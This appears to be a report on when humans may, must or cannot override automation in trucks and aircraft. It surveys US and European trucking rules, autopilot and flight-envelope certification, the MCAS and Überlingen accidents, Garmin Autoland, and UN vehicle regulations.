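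A Kentucky law passed over the governor's veto in 2024 required a human on board any automated truck weighing more than 62,000 pounds, but only through July 2026. HB223 was introduced in 2026 to require a CDL holder to operate any fully autonomous truck. Bills in Florida and New York would also have required a human on board.

Colorado's HB1286 was more specific about what the human must do. It would have required trucks over 26,000 pounds to carry someone with a commercial driver's license, who would have had to monitor the automation and intervene to stop unsafe or illegal driving. If the truck was carrying hazardous materials, that person would also have had to stay in the driver's seat. Drivers who broke the rule would have been fined $1,000 for the first violation and $2,000 for the second, with the fine doubling again for each later one.

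The bill would have required someone on board to supervise the truck, as a Level 2 driver must, even if the manufacturer had designed it as a Level 4 vehicle that needs no supervision. The duty to step in would also have been the clearest statement in any of these laws and bills that a human may overrule the automation, but it would have made the person on board personally liable to fines.

Alaska's HB217 would have banned autonomous trucks over 10,000 pounds from hauling goods unless someone legally qualified to drive the truck was on board and ready to take over if something went wrong. This duty to be ready seems less demanding than Colorado's duty to monitor. Someone who was reading when the truck ran a red light would have broken the Colorado rule, but under Alaska's they could argue that they had not yet needed to act.

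In May 2026 Colorado's legislature sent HB1286 to Governor Jared Polis, who had vetoed a nearly identical bill in 2025. According to CBS News' *Coloradans could vote on requiring human operators in autonomous trucks*, he wrote that Colorado already regulated automated vehicles and that more rules would stifle innovation and make the roads less safe. Supporters of the new bill had considered bypassing him with a referendum, but lawmakers removed the referendum provision before passing the bill. As of that month, Alaska's HB217 had passed the House and was before the Senate. Carriers can confirm the outcome of both bills in the states' official records before planning around them.

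### California's new rules and the Teamsters' suit

In April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) lifted a ban on autonomous vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more that had lasted about a decade. Manufacturers must test with a safety driver on board, then without one, before they can apply to operate commercially. Each stage requires 500,000 miles of driving, according to *California regulators rushed their decision on driverless trucks, Teamsters' lawsuit says* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that by August, Aurora and Kodiak, another developer, were among the first companies with permission to test heavy trucks.

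California therefore requires a human driver only during part of the approval process. After that, it divides the driver's role among several others. Police can send the manufacturer a notice when the vehicle commits a moving violation, which addresses the San Bruno problem. First responders get access to a manual override and a communication link that the company must answer within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can order autonomous vehicles out of an area, and the manufacturer has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. Remote drivers and assistants need suitable licences and training. Heavy trucks must also comply with federal rules, under which it remains uncertain who counts as the driver.

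Teamsters California, a union body representing about 250,000 workers, sued the DMV in August 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had twice vetoed labour-backed limits on autonomous trucks, according to *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026). The union worries about safety and jobs, but its lawsuit is mainly about procedure. California agencies must carry out a detailed economic assessment of any regulation that will cost or benefit the state by more than $50 million in a year. The DMV did not do one because it estimated that the new rules would cost $5.8 million.

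The union puts the direct cost at almost $288 million in the first year, and at almost $576 million with indirect costs, according to Riquelmy in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks*. Much of the gap between the union's figure and the DMV's comes from money that truck developers would spend on buildings, vehicles and staff in California. The union says the DMV should have counted this spending but left it out. If a judge agrees, the DMV's figure will be hard to defend. William Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told the Los Angeles Times that the DMV had not rushed, since it had spent more than a year on proposals, hearings and revisions. His reply does not address the complaint about the missing assessment.

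The union wants an Alameda County judge to set the rules aside. That would presumably bring back the old ban until the DMV completed the assessment, but the DMV could then adopt the same rules again. The ruling would not decide whether a truck needs a human driver. The case was still pending in late August.

### The unfinished federal rules

FMCSA has been asking the public since 2018 how its rules should apply to trucks with an ADS, and last did so formally in 2023. It planned to publish a proposed rule in August 2026. *What DOT's Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the proposal had not appeared when the Department of Transportation released a national strategy on automated vehicles on 3 September. In late October, Land Line's *Flurry of rules from FMCSA headed your way?* (2026) still listed the proposal as pending, with the same August target.

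The proposal could change the rules on licences, driver qualifications, drug testing, driving, equipment and inspection, which include most of the rules where the word "driver" causes problems. Even after publication, it would have no legal force until FMCSA had taken comments and issued a final rule. In the meantime, a carrier planning to run Level 3 or 4 trucks has to work with the existing definitions.

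In May 2026 a House committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill, by 62 votes to 2. According to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight (republished by Mondaq, 2026), the bill would have required every Level 3 truck to have a human fallback driver in the driver's seat who was qualified and licensed to drive it. Time spent monitoring an automated truck, whether from the cab or a remote desk, would have counted as driving time under the limits on working hours.

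Under the bill's second requirement, hours when the ADS drove would have counted against the driver's allowance just as ordinary driving does. This would have had a large effect on the economics of Level 3, because a carrier could not have covered more ground in a day by letting the driver rest while the ADS drove and then take over.

At Level 4, the bill would have required a person on board only for certain loads, such as hazardous materials that need warning placards, or for vehicles mainly carrying children. It would also have confirmed that the federal power to override state truck safety laws covers automated trucks, which might have endangered laws like the one Colorado's legislature wanted. In its more cautious September strategy, the department preferred encouraging consistency among the states to displacing their traditional authority.

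The bill covered whether a human must be present in much more detail than what that human could do. Its closest provision to a right of override required a new advisory committee to recommend, among many other things, requirements to ensure that people on board could safely direct the truck to a "minimal risk condition", such as a stop on the shoulder. A fallback driver would have had a seat, a licence and a limit on hours from the start, but the extent of the driver's authority would have depended on later rules.

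The House never voted on the bill. Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms* (2026) reported that Congress would probably extend the existing transport law instead and leave a long-term bill to the new Congress that convenes on 3 January 2027. It was unclear whether the new members would take up the same text or start again.

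## When a pilot may, must or cannot override the automation

A pilot in command's ability to override the automation depends on the aircraft's design and the certification standards it had to meet. Pilots may override the autopilot and autothrust whenever they judge it necessary, but they cannot fully override some limits in the flight control computers. They must normally follow a resolution advisory, even when a controller tells them to do something else.

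### Pushing against the autopilot

The US certification standard for autopilots on large aircraft, 14 CFR 25.1329 (eCFR, *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*), requires each pilot to have a quick-disconnect control for the autopilot on the control wheel or stick, and another for the autothrust on the thrust levers. The autopilot also "may not create a potential hazard" when the crew applies force against it. The FAA adopted this text in *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) to address weaknesses in earlier systems. The standard applies to new designs and significant changes to existing ones, so an older airliner may not meet it.

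Under the standard, an autopilot must not cause hazardous deviations in the flight path, even when it malfunctions, assuming the pilot begins to correct the problem within a reasonable time. The FAA therefore approves an autopilot on the basis that the pilot will override it when necessary.

The usual method is to press the disconnect button. FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), its guidance for manufacturers, also describes what should happen if the pilot simply pushes or pulls on the controls while the autopilot is engaged:

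1. A light knock, such as a pilot bumping the column while getting into the seat, should have no effect on the autopilot's engagement.
2. A steady push that is too weak to disconnect the autopilot must not create a hazard. The main danger is from trim, the slow adjustment of the tail that relieves steady pressure on the controls. If the autopilot trims the nose up while the pilot pushes it down, the aircraft may pitch up violently when the autopilot disconnects. China Airlines flight 140 crashed in 1994 after a struggle of this kind.
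3. A push strong enough to show that the pilot means to overpower the autopilot should disconnect it. On some types this takes about 25 pounds of force, although manufacturers may set a higher figure for approach and landing to avoid accidental disconnections.
4. A light and a distinctive sound then warn both pilots that one of them must fly by hand. In normal conditions, the aircraft should make no more than a minor unexpected movement.

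Some autopilots stay engaged no matter how much force the pilot applies. The manufacturer must show that such a system stays safe when a pilot pushes against it, including when the pilot suddenly lets go.

The warning in the fourth step matters because a pilot who has overridden part of the automation may not realise it. *The Challenge of Regulation in an Age of Advanced Automation*, an article the UK government published in 2019, describes the crash of an Aeroflot Airbus A310 in Siberia in 1994. The captain had let his children sit at the controls, and one of them pushed against the autopilot for 30 seconds. This disconnected the autopilot from the ailerons, which control bank, but left it in control of everything else. The only warning was a silent light, which the pilots apparently missed because they had trained on Russian aircraft with audible warnings. According to later analysis, they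 could have avoided the crash by letting go of the controls and re-engaging the autopilot. The current US rule requires both a light and a sound when the autopilot disengages, but does not specifically mention partial disengagement.

A pilot should be able to override the autothrust by moving the thrust levers with one hand. The manufacturer can choose whether the autothrust then disconnects or stays engaged, so a pilot needs to know which applies before letting go of the levers.

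The certification rule requires only that pilots be able to override these systems. Their right to do so comes from the rules on command, and an airline's procedures can restrict it, for example by requiring the autopilot for landings in very poor visibility. Pilots must also intervene when the autopilot is taking the aircraft somewhere unsafe or away from its clearance.

### Hard limits and soft limits

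In normal law, even with the autopilot off, an Airbus's flight control computers keep the load on the airframe between minus 1 g and 2.5 g with the flaps retracted, and between 0 and 2 g with the flaps extended. In steady, level flight, the load is 1 g. The computers also prevent the aircraft from banking more than 67 degrees. If the pilot releases the stick at a bank angle above 33 degrees, the aircraft rolls back to 33.

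The load and bank limits are closely related. In a level turn, the load in g is 1 divided by the cosine of the bank angle, which is about 2.56 at 67 degrees. A pilot who banked any further therefore could not hold a level turn within the load limit anyway.

Boeing's 777 uses soft limits. If the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can keep turning it with more force. The control column also becomes harder to pull as the aircraft approaches a stall.

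The argument for hard limits is that a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back and get close to the best climb available, without having to judge how hard to pull to avoid stalling or breaking the aircraft. The argument for soft limits is that an aircraft can usually survive more than its certified load, and a pilot may need that margin. In 1985 the crew of China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747, recovered from a dive over the Pacific at about 5 g, twice the load an Airbus would allow. The aircraft was badly damaged but landed safely. However, an Airbus with working protections might not have entered the dive.

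The FAA's ordinary certification standards did not cover these limits when Airbus introduced them, so the FAA approved the designs under special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular type of aircraft. For later Airbus types, these conditions require the software to let the pilot reach at least 2.5 g with the flaps retracted. The manufacturer may therefore limit the pilot's authority, but only beyond the manoeuvres that the FAA thinks a pilot could reasonably need.

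A hard limit can act when it shouldn't if its data are wrong, as happened on Qantas flight 72 in 2008. The A330's computers had a filter for brief false readings. When the angle of attack appeared to jump, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if a second false reading arrived just as this period ended, the filter let it through. The computers then treated the aircraft as if it were close to a stall and moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, 10 degrees in the nose-down direction. Four of those degrees came from the stall protection and six from a related function meant to stop the nose from rising. In normal law, the captain could not override these commands by pulling on the sidestick.

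Crews can sometimes get around a hard limit if they have time. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze as it climbed out of Bilbao. The stall protection pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet while the pilots pulled back on their sticks. They stopped the descent but had to keep pulling. After consulting the airline's engineers, they switched off some of the units that supply air data to the computers, which put the aircraft into alternate law and removed the stall protection. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then ordered airlines to give their crews a similar procedure.

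Switching off these units overrides the automation indirectly, but it also removes protections that work properly. The crew must then avoid a stall themselves. The crew of Air France flight 447 failed to do this in 2009, after their aircraft had switched to alternate law automatically.

### MCAS and the 737 MAX

The best-known failure of an override involved the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX, which was neither an autopilot nor a hard limit. Boeing added MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines changed the way it handled at high angles of attack. If a sensor showed a high angle while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the main surface of the tail, to push the nose down. The original version relied on one sensor at a time and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds.

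A pilot could interrupt MCAS by trimming the nose up with the switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released the switches. On earlier 737s, pulling back hard on the control column also stopped any nose-down trim. Boeing made this feature inactive whenever MCAS was operating, so the most natural response did not work. Pilots could reliably stop MCAS with two cut-out switches on the centre console, which cut electrical power to the trim motor. The crew then had to turn a wheel by hand to move the stabiliser.

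Boeing did not describe MCAS in the pilots' manuals. On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered the system on a Lion Air flight from Bali to Jakarta. The crew, who had an off-duty pilot with them in the cockpit, used the cut-out switches and landed safely. The next morning a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as flight 610. The captain trimmed against MCAS more than 20 times but did not use the switches. After he handed control to the first officer, the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

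The FAA then ordered airlines to tell their pilots about the cut-out switches. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used them when another false reading triggered MCAS. But they were flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the manual trim wheel extremely hard to turn. They appear to have switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died, which brought the total for the two crashes to 346.

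*The Challenge of Regulation in an Age of Advanced Automation* concluded, before investigators had finished their work, that a human in the cockpit cannot always override the automation. This fairly describes the last minutes of the Ethiopian flight, but the Lion Air crew had a switch that would have stopped MCAS. They had not been given an explanation of the system, which might have led them to use the switch in time. The article also cited Boeing's design philosophy, under which the pilot is the final authority, and questioned whether the company had followed it. Boeing clearly did not follow it when it left the pilots uninformed, and what its employees told the FAA about MCAS later led to a criminal case against the company.

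Boeing had to redesign MCAS before the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. The system now compares the readings of both angle-of-attack sensors and does not activate if they differ significantly. It activates only once each time the angle rises too far, and the pilots can always counter it by pulling on the column. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, and how that system might fail. In 2024 the FAA also rewrote 14 CFR 25.1309, its general standard for aircraft systems, to state explicitly that no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

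These changes also affect what "the pilot can override it" means in certification. The FAA category of supervised automation assumes that the pilot can recognise and correct undesired behaviour. Pilots who have never heard of a system cannot do that reliably, even if they can reach the switch.

### Überlingen and resolution advisories

Collision avoidance systems are unusual because pilots are legally expected to follow them rather than correct them. The system, which pilots usually call TCAS and ICAO calls ACAS, tracks other aircraft by their transponder signals. It first issues a traffic advisory, which warns of a nearby aircraft, and then a resolution advisory if the danger increases. When both aircraft have the system, the units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

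On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo plane were approaching each other at right angles near Überlingen, in southern Germany. They were at the same flight level, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. A controller in Zurich noticed the conflict too late to keep them properly separated and told the Tupolev to descend.

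The 757's collision avoidance system then issued an advisory for its crew to descend as well. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU), the crew switched off the autopilot about two seconds later and pushed the nose down. The Tupolev's system issued an advisory to climb, but its crew kept following the controller's instruction. The 757's crew told Zurich about their descent 23 seconds after receiving their first advisory. Thirteen seconds later, the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. All 71 people on the two aircraft died, 69 of them on the Tupolev.

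The Tupolev's crew did the opposite of what the system advised, but the rules at the time were unclear. According to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008), ICAO had no international standard for a conflict between an advisory and a controller's instruction, only proposed training material that told pilots to follow the advisory. An official at Russia's transport ministry told the German broadcaster DW that the decision was up to the "main pilot". Learmount reported in Flight International that other Russian pilots and authorities gave priority to the controller. He also quoted pilots from British and Danish airlines who would probably have done the same, though they knew their procedures required the opposite.

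The BFU listed incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the causes of the Überlingen collision. Regulators had some warning of the problem, because two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board had nearly collided in similar circumstances in January 2001. The pilot Albright (2012) notes in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* that the US rules were already clear, and he thinks Americans were unfair to blame the Russian crew. The BFU also blamed the Swiss air navigation company for tolerating night shifts in which one controller worked while the other rested.

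### The rules on advisories today

ICAO's procedures now require crews to follow an advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. *ACAS* (2013), a guide for air traffic controllers, reproduces the wording. The European rule, which the UK has kept as the CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, contains the same duty and exception. It also prohibits manoeuvring in the opposite direction to an advisory. The pilot must tell the controller about any departure from the clearance as soon as workload permits, and return to the clearance promptly when the conflict is over.

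The European rule also prohibits the controller from trying to change the aircraft's path after the pilot reports an advisory, until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". During the manoeuvre, the controller is no longer responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from others that the manoeuvre affects. This prevents the kind of competing instruction that the Tupolev's crew received, if the pilot has time to report the advisory.

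US law is less direct. 14 CFR 91.123 permits a pilot to depart from a clearance in response to a resolution advisory but does not require it. The instruction to follow the advisory comes from an FAA circular, AC 120-55C, which a pilot quotes in the online forum discussion *Crew ignored TCAS RA* (2016). The circular is guidance, but an airline can make the instruction binding on its crews through its own procedures. The circular includes the usual safety exception and another for crews who have definitely seen the other aircraft and can keep clear of it.

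European rules do not allow that second exception. EASA has warned that some aircraft manuals could lead pilots to think they may disregard an advisory because of what they can see. *Mandatory Adherence to TCAS RA*, from the Swiss regulator FOCA, explains that avoiding traffic by sight may not always work. The European rule is safer because the pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft or misjudge its path, and cannot see which way the other crew's system has told them to go. A US crew flying in European airspace must follow the European rule.

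Pilots often respond incorrectly to resolution advisories. *TCAS Trouble* (Shieff, 2020) describes a Eurocontrol study of 12 months of flights over central Europe. Crews flew only 38 per cent of advisories correctly, and in 34 per cent of cases the aircraft moved in the wrong direction. These figures do not show why. Crews might have misread the display, trusted their eyes or followed a controller, and better training would help with some of these causes more than others.

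### How a duty to obey fits with final authority

The law requires pilots to follow resolution advisories, so a pilot who follows one is obeying the law rather than the system. Both the CAA's *SERA.3201 General* and Annex 2 also keep the pilot in command responsible for avoiding a collision.

The law limits a pilot's discretion to ignore a collision avoidance advisory because the decision also affects another aircraft. CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)* explains that a crew who ignore an advisory lose their own protection and leave the other aircraft's system with fewer options. The other crew can be worse off than if the first aircraft had no ACAS. They cannot know that the first crew has decided to ignore the advisory, and the captain who made that decision has no authority over their aircraft.

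The safety exception still leaves the final decision to the pilot. Shieff gives terrain and a stall as examples of dangers that can take priority over an advisory. Suppose a crew receive an advisory to descend and a ground-proximity warning to climb at the same time. Under the European rule, they may decline to descend, but the rule's separate ban on manoeuvring in the opposite direction has no exception. To climb, the pilot would have to rely on the general power to depart from the rules of the air when safety makes it absolutely necessary. A sensible regulator would not punish a pilot for avoiding terrain, but the pilot should be able to point to the warning afterwards.

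A pilot usually has to override another automated system to follow an advisory, and may have to do both within a few seconds. IATA, the airlines' trade association, advises crews to disconnect the autopilot and then follow the advisory smoothly and promptly.

### Emergency autoland

Garmin designed Emergency Autoland to fly and land some smaller aircraft when the pilot is unconscious or otherwise unable to fly. A pilot or passenger can start it by pressing a button, and it can start automatically after a loss of cabin pressure or a long period without pilot input. CAA's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) explains that the system chooses an airport, broadcasts its intentions by radio, lands and brakes to a stop. Anyone at the controls can cancel it at any time with the red autopilot disconnect button.

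The system cannot detect other aircraft, does not respond to resolution advisories and will not abandon a landing if something is blocking the runway. A pilot who is still able to fly but leaves it engaged therefore has to watch for these dangers and take over if one appears.

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks. The automation began an emergency descent and then activated Autoland, which flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and landed it safely. According to the operator's statement in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), neither pilot was incapacitated. The operator said they chose to leave the system engaged because of the mountains, cloud, ice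 and unexplained loss of pressure, and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

The operator described this as a use of the pilots' emergency authority under 14 CFR 91.3. The pilots probably did not need that authority just to leave the automation engaged, since choosing how to fly the aircraft is an ordinary part of command. The authority would matter more if they broke a rule in the process, such as the requirement for radio contact at an airport with a control tower.

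Radio contact was the main problem. The system wrongly broadcast that the pilot was incapacitated, and the tower treated the King Air as an aircraft without a working radio. AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado* found no transmission from the pilots on the tower's frequency and could not explain why. But another pilot told AIN that he had heard one of them on the emergency frequency, reporting the loss of pressure. This may be because Autoland, as the CAA describes it, sends calls on the emergency frequency when someone on board presses the transmit button. The pilots may have been using the only frequency the system gave them, and they could not have changed it without taking back control of the whole aircraft from a system the operator called "all-or-nothing".

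The King Air's pilot in command could have cancelled Autoland at any moment and remained legally responsible for the decision not to. AvBrief's *So Who's Really in Charge Here?* argues that Autoland was in charge while it was engaged and that the pilots were passengers by choice, which reasonably describes who was flying but not the law. The FAA and NTSB opened inquiries, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*.

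By October 2026, manufacturers and workshops had installed Autoland on more than 2,500 aircraft of more than 15 models (Walsh, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*). The King Air landing was still the only recorded use in a real emergency (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). The system worked in that landing, but a pilot could have taken over.

| System | Can the pilot override it? | May the pilot override it? | Must the pilot override or obey it? |
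|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot and autothrust | Yes | Yes, unless a procedure requires their use | Must override if they make the flight unsafe or leave the clearance |
| Airbus hard limits | Not directly in normal law | By an approved procedure, or in an emergency | Must follow the procedure if false data trigger a protection |
| Boeing soft limits | Yes, with more force | Yes, if safety requires it | No general duty to do either |
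| Original MCAS | Yes, with the cut-out switches, but recovery was very hard at high speed | Yes | Had to stop it when it wrongly pushed the nose down |
| Resolution advisory | Yes | Only if following it would endanger the aircraft; US guidance also allows for definite visual contact | Must normally obey, even against a controller |
| Emergency autoland | Yes, with the disconnect button | Yes | A pilot who is able to fly must take over if it becomes unsafe |

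## When a truck driver may, must or cannot override the automation

In most of Europe, the law on overriding a truck's automation starts with the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. UN technical regulations set out what the driver must be able to override. The United States has not joined the treaty and has no federal standard yet for emergency braking on heavy trucks, so what American drivers can override depends much more on what the manufacturer chose to build.

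### The Vienna Convention

Article 8 of the *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968) requires that every driver "shall at all times be able to control his vehicle". Under Article 13, drivers must have the vehicle under control in all circumstances, so that they can take proper care and perform any manoeuvre required of them. Article 17 prohibits abrupt braking unless it is necessary for safety.

The treaty binds countries, which must make their own rules of the road conform to it in substance. A truck driver who fails to keep control therefore breaks national traffic law, and each country sets the penalty.

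The UN Treaty Collection's *Convention on Road Traffic* lists 91 parties to the 1968 treaty, including Germany, France, Italy and, since 2018, the United Kingdom. Spain signed but never ratified the treaty, and Ireland is not listed. Norway is a party but has opted out of the Article 8 duty to be able to control the vehicle. The United States belongs to an older treaty, the Geneva Convention of 1949, which also requires a driver. According to the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Convention on Road Traffic*, the 1968 treaty replaces the 1949 one only between countries that have joined both.

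The first of two later amendments on automation took effect in March 2016 and added a paragraph to Article 8 on systems that influence how a vehicle drives. Under the text published in the Dutch official treaty series (Tractatenblad, *Verdrag inzake het wegverkeer*, 2016), a system is compatible with the driver's duty of control if it meets the UN's technical rules, or if the driver can override it or switch it off.

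The treaty therefore gives drivers no general right to override. If a system meets a UN regulation, that regulation determines how much control the driver keeps, and for some systems the driver keeps none. The ability to override or switch off a system matters most for equipment outside the UN rules, such as an aftermarket device that a carrier installs.

Article 34 bis has been in force since 14 July 2022, according to Verdragenbank's *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* (2021). It treats the requirement for a driver as met while a vehicle is using an automated driving system (ADS), if the system complies with the country's technical rules, any applicable international ones and the country's law on operating such vehicles. The explanatory memorandum in the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *Amendments to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* (2020) adds that this does not extend to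 the systems covered by the 2016 amendment. A Level 2 truck therefore still needs a human driver.

Article 34 bis also applies only within the country whose law allows the ADS. Poland does not have to accept a system just because Germany does. If an ADS lawfully drives a truck through Germany towards Poland, and Polish law does not provide for the system, the person in the cab must be driving by the time the truck crosses the border.

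### Emergency braking

UN Regulation 131 covers automatic emergency braking on trucks and buses. These systems typically brake one or two seconds before a predicted crash, according to Seiniger (2021), in *Automatic Emergency Braking Systems (AEBS) for Heavy Vehicles*, a presentation from Germany's federal road research institute. A truck at 90 km/h travels 25 to 50 metres in that time. Seiniger describes the driver as "always in command" and able to overrule the system, because its prediction may be wrong.

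The regulation requires the manufacturer to give the driver a way to interrupt the braking. This can be any deliberate action that shows the driver is aware of the emergency, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor or using the indicator. The manufacturer chooses the action, so a driver who changes trucks should learn it before needing it.

When the system brakes for an overhead sign on an empty road, Article 17 arguably requires the driver to interrupt the braking, because it is abrupt and has no safety purpose. A court would have to allow for how little time the driver had. A driver who cancels the braking when there is a real queue ahead breaches the duty of control in Article 13.

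Regulation 131 allows, but does not require, a switch for turning the system off in advance, and the braking must come back on automatically. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, Germany's expert proposed changes in 2022 to the rules on when it comes back on, for example after a new engine start. National law may restrict use of the switch. The German Federal Ministry of Transport described switching off as "still permissible at the moment", but its notice is undated, so a driver in Germany would need to check whether that is still true.

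In the United States, NHTSA and FMCSA's *Heavy Vehicle Automatic Emergency Braking; AEB Test Devices* (2023) proposed to require automatic emergency braking on new vehicles over 10,000 pounds. The system would brake if the driver did not, or brake harder if the driver braked too lightly. Carriers would also have had to keep the system on while the truck was operating. Medium trucks, from 10,001 to 26,000 pounds, would have had four years to comply, and existing trucks would not have needed the equipment, according to Land Line's *FMCSA, NHTSA announce proposal to require AEBs on heavy vehicles*.

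The two agencies have not issued a final rule. Safety+Health's *New requirements for automatic braking and electronic logging* (2026) reported that they planned to publish a revised proposal in July 2026, but Land Line still listed it as pending in late October. Until a rule takes effect, no federal standard specifies how a heavy-truck driver must be able to cancel false braking. This helps explain why NHTSA had to ask Daimler which pedal movements cancel the braking on a Cascadia.

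### Speed assistance and speed limiters

Intelligent speed assistance works out the speed limit from road signs or a digital map and reacts when the truck exceeds it. The manufacturer can make it react with a warning sound, a vibration, an accelerator pedal that pushes back or automatic slowing. EU Regulation 2019/2144 has required the system on all new cars, vans, trucks and buses since July 2024.

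The regulation requires that the driver be able to exceed the speed the system prompts, normally by keeping or increasing pressure on the accelerator. The driver must also be able to switch the system off, though it comes back on the next time the truck starts. These rules let the driver correct the system when it detects a 50 km/h sign on a slip road and applies it to the motorway, but they do not permit speeding.

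EU law requires goods vehicles over 3.5 tonnes to have a speed limiter set to no more than 90 km/h, and the driver has no control that raises the setting. If a car appears in the oncoming lane when the driver is halfway past another truck, the driver cannot exceed the limiter's setting to finish overtaking. The driver has to allow for this before pulling out, or brake and drop back. The limiter restricts engine power but does not normally apply the brakes, so a loaded truck can still exceed 90 km/h downhill, and the driver must slow it.

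Speed limiters influence how a truck drives, and the driver can neither override them nor switch them off. They are still lawful under the 2016 amendment to the Vienna Convention because they meet UN Regulation No. 89.

American federal law does not require speed limiters. NHTSA and FMCSA proposed requiring them in 2016 and withdrew the proposal in 2025. Many carriers limit their trucks' speed anyway, so their drivers are in the same position as European drivers, except that the employer chose to impose the limit and often set it at a different speed.

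### Lane and speed assistance

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed at Level 2. The driver must be able to override them at any time by steering or braking, and to switch them off. The systems monitor whether the driver is paying attention and give stronger warnings if not.

Steering against such a system should not take much strength. UN Regulation 79, an older regulation on steering, sets a maximum of 50 newtons for overriding a lane-keeping system, about the force needed to hold up a five-kilogram bag. Some airliner autopilots disconnect only at more than twice that force. A truck driver is already holding the wheel and often has to correct the steering within a second.

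In both Europe and the United States, the ordinary rules of driving require a Level 2 driver to override the system whenever it is about to do something unsafe or illegal. If lane-keeping follows old markings into a closed lane at roadworks, the driver must steer out, and waiting for a warning will usually be a poor defence.

### The Level 3 takeover request

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive at Level 3 on motorways. UN members extended it to trucks, buses and coaches in November 2021. Mercedes-Benz, Scania and Volvo helped develop the change, which would apply in 54 countries, according to the trade magazine Prime Mover. The system could then operate only below 60 km/h, mainly in slow traffic, Macau Business reported. A later amendment raised the maximum to 130 km/h, according to Future Transport-News, but a carrier should check the speed for which its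 own trucks are approved.

The system must check that the fallback-ready user is in the driver's seat, belted and available to take over. A takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand, then works as follows:

1. The system detects that it will have to stop driving. The reason may be foreseeable, such as the end of the motorway, or sudden, such as a failed sensor. If the event is foreseeable, the system must ask early enough to stop the truck before reaching it, in case nobody responds.
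2. It signals the user with a light and with a sound or vibration, and keeps driving in the meantime.
3. If the user has not responded, the signal must become stronger no later than four seconds after it began.
4. The user takes hold of the wheel and resumes control, which switches the system off.
5. If the user does nothing, the system begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. It turns on the hazard lights and slows the truck to a stop.

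A truck at 90 km/h travels 25 metres per second, so it covers 100 metres before the signal has to become stronger and 250 metres in the full ten seconds. If it then slows at 4 metres per second squared, the normal maximum for the manoeuvre, it needs about another 78 metres to stop, or about 328 metres in all. At 60 km/h, it covers 167 metres in ten seconds.

The user may not always get ten seconds, because the system may begin to stop the truck immediately after a severe failure. The regulation also does not guarantee that someone who has been reading will understand the surrounding traffic within ten seconds, which is a question for the takeover experiments.

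The user can also take over without a request, by steering, braking or switching the system off. But Regulation 157 makes an exception that has no equivalent at Level 2. If the system detects that the user's input is about to cause a collision, it may reduce or suppress that input. For example, if a user wakes up, panics and steers towards a car in the next lane, the system may resist the steering and delay switching off until the danger has passed. This could prevent a crash, but if the sensors are wrong about the car, the user will have to struggle for control of the truck, as the captain of Qantas flight 72 did with his aircraft.

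National law determines when the user must step in. Under sections 1a and 1b of Germany's Road Traffic Act, the user may look away from the road while the system drives, but must stay alert enough to respond. The user must take over without delay when the system signals for it, or when it is obvious that the conditions for using the system are no longer met. For example, a user who notices thick smoke ahead must take over without waiting for a signal. A user who was looking at a screen is easier to excuse for missing a faint sign of trouble than for missing an alarm.

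### The 2026 regulations on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that writes vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One text, UN Regulation 185, sets the conditions for approving vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS) and covers goods vehicles of all sizes (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The other, a Global Technical Regulation, contains similar requirements for countries that use a different approval system.

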